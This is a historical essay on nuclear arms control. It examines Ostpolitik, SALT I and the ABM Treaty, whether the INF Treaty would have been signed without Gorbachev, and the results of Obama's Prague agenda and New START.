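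Brandt signed treaties with the Soviet Union in August 1970 and with Poland that December. In them, West Germany renounced force and accepted Europe's existing borders, including the loss of Germany's former eastern territories to Poland and the Soviet Union. A treaty with East Germany followed in December 1972. Brandt's Eastern policy (*Ostpolitik*) settled much of the dispute that had caused the 1955 negotiations to fail, though Germany remained divided.

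Brandt had been working towards this policy since he became foreign minister in 1966, so it predated his chancellorship. His new coalition freed him to carry it out, because he no longer had to govern with Christian Democrats who opposed it. Their opposition also makes it easier to judge what a Christian Democratic chancellor would have done. In April 1972 they tried to replace Brandt with their own leader, Rainer Barzel, and fell two votes short. East German intelligence had bribed at least one of the deputies who saved Brandt. On 17 May the Bundestag approved the treaties with Moscow and Warsaw, with most Christian Democrats abstaining. A Christian Democratic chancellor would hardly have signed those texts in 1970, though one might have accepted them eventually. When the party returned to power in 1982, Helmut Kohl kept the treaties.

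### Ratification and decline

Nixon's agreements met much less opposition in Washington. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty on 3 August 1972 by 88 votes to 2. Lang (2017) reports in *SMDC History*, a history of the US Army's missile defence command, that the two opponents, James Buckley of New York and James Allen of Alabama, called it immoral to give up a means of defending the population. Kissinger's office had expected more opposition, predicting in its *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) that critics would call the permitted defences worthless around the missile fields and useless around Washington. The administration soon dropped its plan for the Washington site when Congress and the public opposed it.

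Nixon submitted the SALT I interim agreement to both houses as an executive agreement, so it did not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Congress approved it by a large majority, but Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democratic senator, persuaded his colleagues to add a demand that no later treaty set lower limits on strategic forces for the United States than for the Soviet Union.

Krepon dates a serious backlash against SALT to within two years of the vote. It arose partly because the freeze let both sides go on modernising their missiles and adding warheads. In July 1970 Kissinger had told Nixon that a limited agreement would create pressure to cut back MIRVs and would help shift priorities from military to civilian programmes, but neither happened. Bečka argues that détente lost public support once it failed to bring the results that Nixon and Kissinger had promised. The Watergate scandal then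 weakened Nixon, who resigned in August 1974, and his successor, Gerald Ford, faced growing conservative opposition. Hagopian adds that many of the Americans who had turned against the Vietnam War were frustrated hawks who wanted to fight it harder, so there was still support for a tougher line. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended what remained of détente and any chance that the Senate would approve SALT II, the successor treaty signed that June.

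The ABM Treaty lasted longer. In 1974 the two countries amended it to allow one missile-defence site each. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow, and the United States closed its site in North Dakota in 1976. The treaty remained in force after the Soviet Union ended, but by the late 1990s many in Washington worried more about missiles from smaller states such as North Korea. Bill Clinton tried to amend the treaty and left the decision on building new defences to his successor. George W. Bush took office in January 2001 determined to end the treaty's limits. After the attacks of 11 September, according to the National Security Archive, he postponed some tests to win Russia's support, but in December he gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. The United States left in June 2002. The next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would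 have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles but had never come into force.

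## Would the INF Treaty have been signed without Gorbachev?

On 8 December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty. Reagan had proposed its central bargain in 1981, and Soviet leaders had immediately dismissed it as a "propaganda ploy". Gorbachev's rise to power was one of several changes between the proposal and the signing. It looks decisive because Reagan was president both times, but by 1987 the United States also had missiles in Western Europe to give up in return, and the Soviet economy had stagnated for six more years. Reagan had also begun to speak more warmly about the Soviet Union 14 months before Gorbachev took power.

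### From the SS-20 to the walkout

In 1976 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile that carried three nuclear warheads and could hit any city in Western Europe but not the mainland United States. Savranskaya and Blanton describe in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* how a few officials in charge of defence and arms production made the decision to deploy it without expert advice, under pressure from missile designers and factories.

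In December 1979 the NATO countries agreed on a double response: the United States would put 572 missiles in Western Europe from late 1983, and in the meantime it would offer to negotiate limits on both sides. Most were slow, low-flying cruise missiles, but 108 were Pershing II ballistic missiles, which could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes. American specialists thought the Pershing was less capable than Soviet leaders feared, but those leaders never believed them, and Gorbachev later called it "a gun pressed to our temple".

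In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and its older missiles of the same class. Critics called this "zero option" lopsided because the United States would give up only missiles it had not yet deployed. Hunt and Reynolds, in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*, report that the Pentagon saw the offer as a public relations gesture and that American hawks expected Moscow to refuse. But Reagan meant it, and according to Fischer, in *Nuclear Abolitionism, the Strategic Defense Initiative, and the 1987 Intermediate Nuclear Forces*, he had called for the elimination of nuclear weapons about 150 times by the time he left office.

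In July 1982 the two chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, worked out a compromise during a walk in the Jura mountains. Each side would keep 75 launchers in Europe, and the United States would give up the Pershings. Both governments rejected it. In March 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and two weeks later announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences against nuclear missiles, some of them in space. Soviet leaders feared that SDI would let the United States attack without facing retaliation. In November, as the first American missiles arrived in Europe, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in Geneva.

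### Reagan changes his tone

That same month Soviet intelligence warned the Kremlin that a NATO exercise, Able Archer, might be cover for a surprise attack. Hunt and Reynolds write that the Soviet reaction shocked Reagan and led to a conciliatory speech in January 1984, in which he imagined an American and a Soviet couple meeting and finding they had much in common. The change was partly one of emphasis, since a presidential directive of January 1983 had already listed negotiation among the aims of US policy, and Reagan had been writing private letters to Soviet leaders. But Gorbachev cannot have caused the change, because he had not yet taken power, and it did not come from a new American president either.

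Reagan's re-election in November 1984 gave him more freedom to negotiate, and George Shultz, his secretary of state, was winning more of his arguments with the Pentagon. In January 1985 Shultz persuaded the Soviet government to resume arms talks in Geneva. Konstantin Chernenko, Leonid Brezhnev's second short-lived successor, still led the Soviet Union, and Andrei Gromyko, foreign minister since 1957, still ran its diplomacy. The old leadership had therefore agreed to resume talks before Gorbachev took power, though it had not changed its terms.

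### Gorbachev takes power

Chernenko died on the evening of 10 March 1985. Gorbachev called and chaired a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that night, and by the next day the party had unanimously elected him general secretary. An article in Baltic Worlds calls it a myth that his colleagues chose him because he was a reformer. But his views on nuclear weapons were already known. Goldfien's *To Agree or Not to Agree* points to his visit to Britain in 1984, when he publicly proposed talks on eliminating them altogether. Its theory is that rivals make peace most easily when a hawk leads the democracy and a dove leads the autocracy.

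Within four months Gorbachev had replaced Gromyko with Eduard Shevardnadze, who had little experience of foreign policy and owed his position to Gorbachev. Gromyko became head of state, a largely ceremonial post, and kept his seat in the Politburo. When Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva that November, they agreed on no arms cuts but jointly declared that nobody could win a nuclear war. Gorbachev came away convinced that Reagan really wanted to abolish nuclear weapons.

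On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev publicly proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons by the year 2000. In the first stage of his plan, the superpowers would halve their long-range weapons and remove all medium-range missiles from Europe. From 1990 Britain, France and China would freeze their arsenals, and all the nuclear powers would scrap their short-range weapons and stop testing. From 1995 they would destroy whatever was left. The plan also banned weapons in space, which would have ruled out much of SDI.

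This plan came from the military, not from Gorbachev's reformist advisers. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had put a small group of officers to work on it in secret in the spring of 1985. Savranskaya and Blanton trace the thinking behind it to military studies of 1968 and 1972. Soviet doctrine required the army to advance 150 kilometres a day across Europe, but the studies found that it could not manage even 50 on a nuclear battlefield, and that radiation would kill most of the soldiers. Without nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would have kept its advantage in troops and tanks. Akhromeyev's group thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse, and hoped at least for a propaganda success.

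Both the zero option and the abolition plan thus came from officials who expected the other side to refuse, but in each case their own leader took the idea seriously. Andrei Grachev, Gorbachev's spokesman and biographer, adds that Gorbachev "trapped" his generals by adopting their own plan, since they could hardly oppose deep cuts afterwards.

According to the National Security Archive (2016), Reagan first asked why they should wait until 2000. Caspar Weinberger, his defence secretary, thought the plan was an attempt to kill SDI. British prime minister Margaret Thatcher strongly opposed abolition, while West German chancellor Helmut Kohl supported it. Reagan's reply in February dealt only with medium-range missiles. Gorbachev concluded that Washington had never taken his proposal seriously.

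### Reykjavik

Gorbachev then asked for a quick meeting, and the two leaders met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. The American documents in *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) show that Washington expected little. Shultz thought the meeting would prepare for a later summit, and a White House briefing paper predicted that Gorbachev would be "coy". Instead he offered to halve long-range weapons and eliminate medium-range missiles in Europe. He also agreed to leave out British and French weapons, which Moscow had long wanted to count. By the second day they were discussing the abolition of all nuclear weapons.

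The summit between Reagan and Gorbachev broke up over SDI. Gorbachev wanted both countries to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and wanted the Americans to confine SDI research to the laboratory. Reagan refused and offered to share the technology once it existed. Gorbachev replied that the United States would not even share milking machines. A Soviet adviser, Georgy Arbatov, told Nitze that the American position required "an exceptional level of trust".

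Reagan and Gorbachev may have failed to reach a deal at Reykjavik over a minor difference. Fischer thinks SDI would have remained a laboratory experiment for two decades anyway, and Shultz later said that agreeing to confine it to the laboratory would have been like giving Gorbachev "the sleeves from our vest". On 30 October the Politburo discussed allowing tests in the air and on the ground, though not in space, but by then the chance of a deal had passed. The Iran-Contra scandal, over secret American arms sales to Iran, was about to weaken Reagan, and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that giving up ballistic missiles would mean spending much more on other forces.

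The two sides had nevertheless agreed on most of the terms of a deal on medium-range missiles, but Gorbachev would sign it only as part of a package with long-range weapons and limits on SDI.

### The Politburo unties the package

In early February 1987 a group of prominent Americans, including Henry Kissinger, told Akhromeyev in Moscow that the package was blocking progress. On 25 February Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, made the same point in a long memorandum to Gorbachev. Yakovlev hardly mentioned Soviet security. He argued mainly that only a major new offer could produce any treaty before Reagan left office, because the American right was strong, the scandal had weakened Reagan and a presidential election was coming. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear testing, which would damage its reputation in Europe.

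The Politburo met the next day, and notes of the meeting are in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*. Gorbachev began by complaining that the Geneva talks were coming to a dead end. Gromyko then suggested taking the SS-20s out of the package. He said it would be a step backwards but might bring a partial agreement. Yegor Ligachev, who later led the conservative resistance to Gorbachev's reforms, wanted to offer cuts in medium-range missiles immediately, arguing that this would win over public opinion without making the Soviet Union less safe.

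Gorbachev hesitated. He said the Soviet Union needed the SS-20s to delay SDI, and he asked whether he could trade them for an agreement on Afghanistan. When the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, brought up the British and French missiles, Gorbachev answered that there would be no war with Britain or France. He ended the discussion with "let's untie the package". He had suggested a statement in mid-March, but made the announcement two days after the discussion.

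Gromyko's suggestion may not mean that the old guard was ahead of Gorbachev. The National Security Archive (2019) thinks the leaders had probably made the decision privately before the session, in which case the suggestion was partly for show. Gorbachev had also created the position Gromyko was working with. By February 1987 the Soviet side had already offered to eliminate its medium-range missiles in Europe, and the remaining question was whether to keep the link to SDI. As foreign minister, Gromyko had opposed the zero option, and in October 1986 he had regarded even the looser limits on SDI tests as a serious concession.

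### What Gorbachev gave up

The talks then moved quickly, mainly because Gorbachev made concessions. In March the Soviet side proposed inspections at any time and place, which was more than the Americans would accept on their own territory. In April Shultz went to Moscow and pressed for the treaty to cover shorter-range missiles, including the new Oka. Gorbachev agreed, although the Soviet army had tested the Oka only to 400 kilometres and the treaty's lower limit was to be 500.

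Gorbachev and Shevardnadze kept the generals out of the Oka decision. Akhromeyev normally attended such meetings, but they invited him only for the second half, after Gorbachev had made the concession. The next day's press reports gave the impression that he had been there throughout. Sokolov called the decision a "state crime". At the end of May a West German teenager, Mathias Rust, flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov. He presented the Oka decision to the Politburo only in July. The military gave up its resistance a week before the signing.

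The generals had a weaker case than they admitted in public. A Soviet briefing note of October 1987 stated that a modified Oka could fly up to 600 kilometres and advised against telling the Americans.

On the Western side, Reagan overruled Weinberger, who wanted to keep some medium-range missiles with non-nuclear warheads. He also appealed privately to Kohl about West Germany's own Pershing missiles. In August Kohl promised to dismantle them once the superpowers had destroyed theirs.

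The treaty banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, anywhere in the world and with any kind of warhead. It did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft. The United States and the Soviet Union had three years to destroy their banned missiles.

| Missiles destroyed | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate range (1,000 to 5,500 km) | 889 | 677 |
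| Shorter range (500 to 1,000 km) | 957 | 169 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

Earlier agreements had relied on satellites to check compliance, and in 1955 Khrushchev had rejected even aerial photography. Under the INF Treaty, each side sent inspectors to the other's missile bases, often at short notice, and watched the missiles being destroyed. Each could also station inspectors permanently outside one of the other's former missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. The inspections were to last 13 years. The US Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5 on 27 May 1988, two days before Reagan arrived in Moscow for another summit.

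### Did Western pressure force the treaty?

Reagan's officials called their policy "peace through strength". According to Fischer, they believed Soviet leaders would make concessions only to a strong and determined opponent. They expected an American military build-up to match Soviet forces, discourage further expansion and eventually persuade Moscow to reduce its arsenal. Without the build-up, Reagan said in 1982, the Soviets would have "little incentive to negotiate".

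The treaty itself supports part of this. Soviet leaders refused the zero option when the United States had no missiles in Europe and accepted it once the Pershings were there. Getting the Pershings removed was one of the Soviet military's main reasons for supporting a treaty. If West European protesters had stopped the deployment in 1983, Gorbachev would have had much less to gain by giving up the SS-20s.

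Fischer argues that SDI slowed the treaty, because it gave Soviet conservatives a reason to resist cuts and led Gorbachev to tie a deal on the missiles to it. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington until 1986, thought that Reagan's belligerence had "backfired". In an interview for Rorotoko's *The Human Factor* (2021), Archie Brown, a British historian of Soviet politics, rejects altogether the idea that the Cold War ended because the Soviet Union could not keep up militarily.

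Reagan's softer tone in 1984 can support either answer. Hunt and Reynolds say that the White House believed the successful missile deployments and Soviet alarm over SDI had strengthened its bargaining position, so negotiating from strength was the next step in the plan. But Reagan also changed his tone because he had learned how frightened Soviet leaders were. The same pressure that preceded Gorbachev's concessions had led the previous Soviet leadership to walk out of the talks.

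### Did economic decline leave no choice?

*Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2000) makes the best case against giving Gorbachev most of the credit, based on the weakness of the Soviet economy. Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960 and dropped sharply in the mid-1970s. In the decade before 1985, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one, according to CIA estimates that probably overstated Soviet performance. At its peak relative to the American economy, in 1970, the Soviet economy was only 57% as large. Hunt and Reynolds put military spending at 20 or 30% of Soviet output.

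Brooks and Wohlforth add that the Soviet Union was falling behind in technology because it had cut itself off from multinational companies, which were spreading research and production across many countries. Western governments also restricted technology sales to it and were unlikely to relent while it remained hostile. These problems help explain why it made a concession that saved little money directly. Destroying missiles it had already built was expensive, but better relations with the West might bring investment and new technology.

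Their main evidence is that most conservatives went along with Gorbachev's foreign policy because they saw the same problems he did. If the decline had seemed serious only to people with his ideas, the conservatives should have fought the policy hard. At the Washington summit in December 1987, Akhromeyev told Shultz that his country was in trouble, and "that is why we made such a lopsided deal on INF".

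Brown, in the same interview, calls the economic explanation "a great oversimplification", and Baltic Worlds points out that the economy in 1985 was stagnant but not in crisis. Growth was also slow in Brezhnev's last years and under the two leaders who briefly succeeded him, yet all three kept the SS-20s. Brooks and Wohlforth reasonably answer that each further year of stagnation made it harder to believe the problem was temporary. Trachtenberg, in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, discusses the argument that the Soviet Union had begun to pull back before 1985 by capping the growth of military spending and privately giving up the idea of using force to keep Eastern European allies in line.

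A harder problem is that conservatives who accepted Gorbachev's policy might not have started it themselves. Brooks and Wohlforth concede that we can never know how far the conservatives wanted to retreat, since others were already doing it for them. They set out to explain the broad retreat in Soviet foreign policy, and acknowledge that many conservatives opposed particular concessions, including the one on the Oka. Economic decline therefore helps explain why Moscow wanted a calmer relationship with Washington, but does little to explain why it accepted these terms.

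### Did scientists and peace movements supply the ideas?

The political scientists Matthew Evangelista and Thomas Risse put more weight on ideas that crossed borders. Brooks and Wohlforth place them among the scholars who think that international networks of experts developed new ideas about security and passed them to politicians. In Evangelista's account, Soviet scientists who met Western colleagues through conferences and joint projects gained influence when a general secretary was willing to listen. The centralised state made it hard for them to reach the leadership, but once they did, their ideas could quickly become policy.

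Soviet scientists helped to remove the main obstacle of 1986, the dispute over SDI. Soviet designers had considered space weapons in the late 1970s, so Soviet experts knew how difficult SDI would be. They told the leadership that it was unlikely to work soon, and that cheap countermeasures could defeat it if it did. The physicists Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev helped to calm Gorbachev's fears. Early in 1987 Andrei Sakharov, the dissident physicist whom Gorbachev had just released from internal exile, publicly urged a separate agreement on medium-range missiles.

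Savranskaya and Blanton argue from Gorbachev's papers that Yakovlev and others prompted the decision to separate the INF Treaty from the dispute over SDI, though some writers credit Sakharov's speech. If, as Fischer writes, the experts had largely dismissed SDI by the time Gorbachev took power, it is puzzling that he held up the treaty over it for almost two years.

Peace movements failed to keep American missiles out of Europe, but Soviet leaders cared what the marchers thought. Much of the Politburo's discussion in February 1987 was about how Europeans would see the return to nuclear testing. Western opinion may also have influenced Reagan in 1984, when he was running for re-election and many voters feared nuclear war, though his own horror of nuclear weapons was much older.

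All this makes Gorbachev more important, because the reformers needed a leader who would promote them. The military studies, the scientists' doubts about SDI and the reformers' plans were all available before 1985. In 1982 Anatoly Chernyaev, later Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, had listed removing SS-20s from Europe among his aims. English's *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* criticises Brooks and Wohlforth for neglecting such "new thinkers", and argues that their influence cannot be reduced to economics.

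### What would Grishin or Romanov have done?

Brown's arguments suggest that the INF Treaty would not have been signed without Gorbachev. In *When Gorbachev Took Charge* (Brown, 2010), he writes that memoirs, interviews and archives show the views of every other Politburo member in March 1985, and that none of them would have undertaken radical reform. He repeats the argument in *Mikhail Gorbachev* (Brown, 2021), where he rejects the idea that another leader would have had to do much the same. He considers Western leaders easier to replace. In Prospect's *Interview with historian Archie Brown*, he said that others in Reagan's or Thatcher's place would have had to be "remarkably obtuse" not to respond to the changes in the Soviet Union.

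Brown is persuasive about free elections and the freedom of Eastern Europe, his main examples. An arms treaty is a less radical step, and the Soviet Union had signed several under Brezhnev. Gorbachev's rivals are usually named as Viktor Grishin, who ran the party in Moscow, and Grigory Romanov, who oversaw the arms industry. Under either man the Geneva talks would probably have continued, since they had resumed before Chernenko died. The General Staff would still have wanted to get rid of the Pershings, and the economy would still have been a reason to avoid a new arms race.

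That could well have led to a treaty with equal ceilings, similar to the 1982 compromise. Reagan had proposed equal numbers as an interim step in 1983. Eliminating the missiles worldwide is much harder to imagine under Grishin or Romanov. Gorbachev had to accept cuts more than twice as large as the American ones, admit foreign inspectors, and give up the Oka against the wishes of his defence minister and his most cooperative marshal. Economic conditions did not require him to hide that last decision from the military.

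The timing also suggests that Gorbachev mattered. Within a year of taking power, he offered to remove the missiles from Europe, although the economy and the military balance had changed little. The treaty also needed the Pershings, a president who had been sincere in proposing the zero option in 1981, and Kohl's decision in August 1987. Reagan seems less replaceable than Brown allows. Many American hawks had backed the zero option because they expected Moscow to reject it, and another president might have preferred to keep some missiles once the Soviet Union said yes.

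### The end of the treaty

Both countries had destroyed the last of the missiles by mid-1991, and the inspections ended on schedule ten years later. The ban had no end date, but it bound only the United States and the former Soviet republics, while China and other countries built the kinds of missiles it prohibited. By 2007 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, was complaining that the treaty no longer served Russia's interests.

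In 2014 Barack Obama's administration accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile within the banned range. Russia denied it and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its missile defence launchers in Romania, which Moscow said could also fire cruise missiles. Obama kept the United States in the treaty and tried to get Russia to comply again. His successor, Donald Trump, announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

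Trump's election probably determined when the United States left the treaty, since Obama had faced the same Russian violation and stayed in. But the NATO allies also concluded that Russia was in breach, and another president would have found it hard to keep observing a ban indefinitely while Russia ignored it. Gorbachev had accepted unequal cuts because he saw the treaty as a first step towards a partnership with the United States and a world without nuclear weapons. Putin did not share those hopes. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The following August it dropped its promise not to be the first to deploy such weapons.

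## What did Obama's nuclear agenda and the reset with Russia achieve?

On 5 April 2009, less than three months after taking office, Barack Obama told a crowd in Prague that the United States would seek a world without nuclear weapons, though the goal might not be reached in his lifetime. No president had publicly set that goal in more than 20 years, according to Physics Today's *Obama aiming for a nuclear-weapons-free world* (2009), and Obama had already endorsed it in his campaign. *Remarks in Prague, Czech Republic* (Obama, 2009), the official text of the speech, lists nearer-term steps, most of them specific enough to check.

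| Promise in April 2009 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A binding arms treaty with Russia by the end of the year | Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START in April 2010 | Done, about three months late |
| Further cuts, with all nuclear powers taking part | Russia did not take up an American offer in 2013 | Not done |
| US ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests | Obama never asked for a Senate vote | Not done |
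| A verified ban on producing material for weapons | Pakistan blocked the talks | Not done |
| A smaller role for nuclear weapons in US strategy | A 2010 review ruled out nuclear attacks on most non-nuclear states, but not first use | Partly done |
| A summit on nuclear security within a year | Four summits took place between 2010 and 2016 | Done |
| All vulnerable nuclear material secure within four years | More than a dozen countries gave up theirs, but large stocks remained elsewhere | Partly done |
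| An international bank of reactor fuel | It opened in Kazakhstan in 2017 | Done, after Obama left office |
| Talks with Iran | They led to a nuclear deal in 2015, which the United States left in 2018 | Done, then undone |

Obama did not get the Senate to ratify the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, which cannot take effect until the United States and several other named states ratify it. The Senate had rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Obama had promised to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but he put New START first, and by the time that passed, his party had lost too many Senate seats for him to try. Russia withdrew its own ratification in 2023. In 2026 Chinese and American officials met quietly to discuss US allegations that China had resumed testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

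The proposed ban on producing material for nuclear weapons failed even though Obama accepted verification, which George W. Bush's administration had opposed. In May 2009 the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, agreed to start work. But it acts only by consensus, and Pakistan blocked the talks because it feared that a ban would lock in India's larger stock of material. Obama could do little to change Pakistan's position.

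The nuclear security summits needed neither consensus nor Senate approval, because each country brought its own pledges. Ukraine, for example, gave up its highly enriched uranium. Of everything on the list, the summits probably depended most on Obama personally, since no deadline required them and they ended with his presidency. But much of the work of removing nuclear material continued programmes begun under Bush. Russia stayed away from the last summit, in 2016.

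### A treaty with a deadline

Any president taking office in January 2009 would have had reason to seek a new treaty with Russia, whether or not they shared Obama's ideals. The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev had signed, was due to expire on 5 December 2009, and the United States would then lose the right to inspect Russian missiles. George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin had agreed on lower limits in the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) of 2002, but it relied on START I's inspections.

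American and Russian officials had been discussing a replacement since 2006. Russia wanted a full treaty that limited missiles and bombers as well as warheads, while the Bush administration at first wanted only to keep some of the monitoring. At Sochi in April 2008, Bush and Putin agreed to work towards a legally binding arrangement. The Americans still had in mind an agreement as loose as SORT, and the two sides had not agreed on a text when Bush left office.

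### The reset and missile defence

Relations with Russia were poor when Obama took office because Russia had invaded Georgia in August 2008. In February 2009 the new vice president, Joe Biden, said it was time "to press the reset button", and *reset* became the name of the policy. Obama and Medvedev met in London on 1 April. In a joint statement, reprinted in the journal Disarmament Diplomacy, they declared that the era when their countries saw each other as enemies was "long over". Work on New START began at that meeting.

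Russia also had a new president, because the constitution barred Putin from a third consecutive term. In May 2008 his protégé Medvedev took over the presidency and Putin became prime minister. Most observers thought Putin kept the final say, but Medvedev had some freedom. In March 2011 he had Russia abstain in a UN vote that authorised air attacks in Libya, and when Putin compared the resolution to a medieval call for a crusade, Medvedev publicly rebuked him. It is hard to find a similar difference between them on arms control. In December 2009, while Medvedev's negotiators were working on a treaty, Putin said publicly that American missile defence was the main obstacle to it.

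George W. Bush had planned to put ten interceptors in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic to stop missiles from Iran. Russian leaders feared that the system could grow until it threatened their own deterrent, much as Soviet leaders had feared American defences since the 1960s. In Prague, Obama said he would go ahead as long as Iran posed a threat and the system was affordable and proven. DW's *Obama speech* (2009) predicted that this could anger Russia. In September he cancelled both sites and planned instead to put interceptors on ships and, later, on land in Romania and Poland. The new system was designed at first to stop shorter-range missiles. Robert Gates, the defence secretary Obama had kept on from the Bush administration, recommended the change.

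That removed one quarrel but did not settle the dispute over missile defence. Early in 2010 Medvedev pressed for limits on missile defence in the treaty, and Obama refused. The final text forbids converting launchers for offensive missiles into launchers for interceptors, which the United States had never meant to do. Russia declared that it might withdraw if American defences grew too much. It later answered American accusations that it had violated the INF Treaty with a counter-accusation about the Romanian site.

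The reset had some results beyond the treaty. Russia let American troops and weapons cross its airspace on the way to Afghanistan, and in June 2010 it voted for UN sanctions on Iran. With American support, it joined the World Trade Organization in 2012.

### What New START limited

Obama and Medvedev signed the New START treaty in Prague on 8 April 2010, and it came into force on 5 February 2011. Each side had seven years to meet the limits. The first column below gives the limits, from the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). The others show how many weapons each side had a few months after the treaty took effect.

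| | Limit | United States, September 2011 | Russia, September 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed long-range warheads | 1,550 | 1,790 | 1,566 |
| Deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers | 700 | 822 | 516 |
| Launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 1,043 | 871 |

Russia was already almost at the warhead limit and far below the limit on deployed missiles and bombers, because it was retiring old Soviet missiles faster than it could replace them. These figures support the treaty's American critics, who argued in 2010 that Russia would cut its forces with or without an agreement. The main gain for Washington was knowing what forces Russia had.

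START I had credited every missile of a given type with the same number of warheads, whether or not it carried that many. By this rule the United States had over 5,900 deployed warheads in July 2009, although the Pentagon put the true figure below 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. New START required each side to declare the number on each individual missile. Inspectors could then choose a missile at short notice and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design but had to leave the number visible, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Each side could make 18 inspections a year. The two governments also exchanged full data twice a year and notified each other of changes in between. Each bomber, however, counted as one warhead no matter how many it could carry.

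### The price of 71 votes

SORT had passed the Senate 95 to 0 in 2003. Obama's officials expected New START to pass easily too, since its terms were similar and its verification stronger. But Obama needed at least nine Republican votes, and many Republicans doubted that a president who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons would bargain hard. Senator Jeff Sessions of Alabama said that someone with that philosophy would not be an effective negotiator. *The Ratification Premium*, by Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, traces the concessions Obama made to win enough support, and treats them as an example of doves having to concede more than hawks to get a treaty ratified.

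The Republicans let Jon Kyl of Arizona, a long-standing opponent of arms treaties, bargain on their behalf. When Obama submitted the treaty in May 2010, he promised $80 billion over ten years to modernise the nuclear arsenal. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty in September by 14 votes to 4. After large Republican gains in the November elections, Obama added $4.1 billion, bringing the total to about $85 billion, but Kyl still withdrew his support. The administration kept the offer open and won over another Republican, Bob Corker of Tennessee. It also gathered endorsements from Republican former secretaries of state and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. On 18 December Obama wrote to the Senate that the treaty would not limit missile defence. The Senate approved it four days later by 71 votes to 26.

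Thirteen Republicans voted yes. In January three of them left the Senate, and the Democrats and their allies fell from 58 seats to 53. Those 53 senators and the ten remaining Republicans would have given the treaty 63 votes, four short of two-thirds if every senator voted, so Obama would probably have lost if he had waited a few weeks.

The concessions have outlasted the treaty, and the United States is now building a new land-based missile, a new bomber and a new missile submarine. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) cites an estimate that running and modernising US nuclear forces could cost over $95 billion a year. Much of this modernisation would have happened anyway because the old weapons were wearing out. The Senate also declared in its resolution that further arms reductions should be made by treaty, so any later president would again need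 the votes of two thirds of senators.

### Did the treaty need Obama?

Obama does well on the first test, whether policy moved soon after the change of leader. Within ten weeks of his inauguration, the United States agreed to negotiate a full treaty, whereas the Bush administration had held out for a looser one. The third test, whether the move had begun before the change, counts against him, because Bush and Putin had already agreed at Sochi on the principle of a binding successor to START.

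The likely alternative to Obama was John McCain, the Republican he beat in 2008. In a speech that May, McCain said he shared Ronald Reagan's dream of abolishing nuclear weapons and called for a new agreement with Russia and binding verification based on START I. He voted against New START in 2010, but a senator's vote against another president's treaty is weak evidence of what he would have signed as president. The START I inspections would have expired under him too, and Russia would still have wanted limits on an American force it could no longer match.

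McCain would have had more trouble with Moscow than with the Senate. He wanted to expel Russia from the G8, the group of leading economies, and he supported the planned interceptors in Poland. With the interceptors still going ahead, Medvedev and Putin might well have refused to sign a treaty. A treaty still seems more likely than not under McCain, but it would probably have come later, set weaker limits and needed fewer concessions at home. Most of the rest of the Prague agenda would have lapsed, as it did under Obama.

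### How the window closed

In September 2011 Putin and Medvedev announced that they would swap jobs. The following March, in Seoul, an open microphone picked up Obama telling Medvedev that he would have more flexibility on missile defence after his election, and Medvedev promising to pass this on to Vladimir. Putin returned as president in May 2012. In June 2013 Obama offered in Berlin to cut deployed long-range warheads by up to a third if Russia did the same. Russia never accepted, insisting that any further cuts take account of missile defence, precise non-nuclear weapons and the arsenals of other countries. That August Obama cancelled a meeting with Putin after Russia gave asylum to Edward Snowden, who had leaked American intelligence secrets. In March 2014 Russia annexed Crimea.

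Relations had begun to worsen before Putin returned to the presidency, so his return alone doesn't explain the change. Western governments used the UN resolution on Libya to help overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, which angered Medvedev as well as Putin. In November 2011 Medvedev, still president, threatened to aim missiles at the new American missile defences and to leave New START. The treaty survived, and both countries met its limits on time in February 2018.

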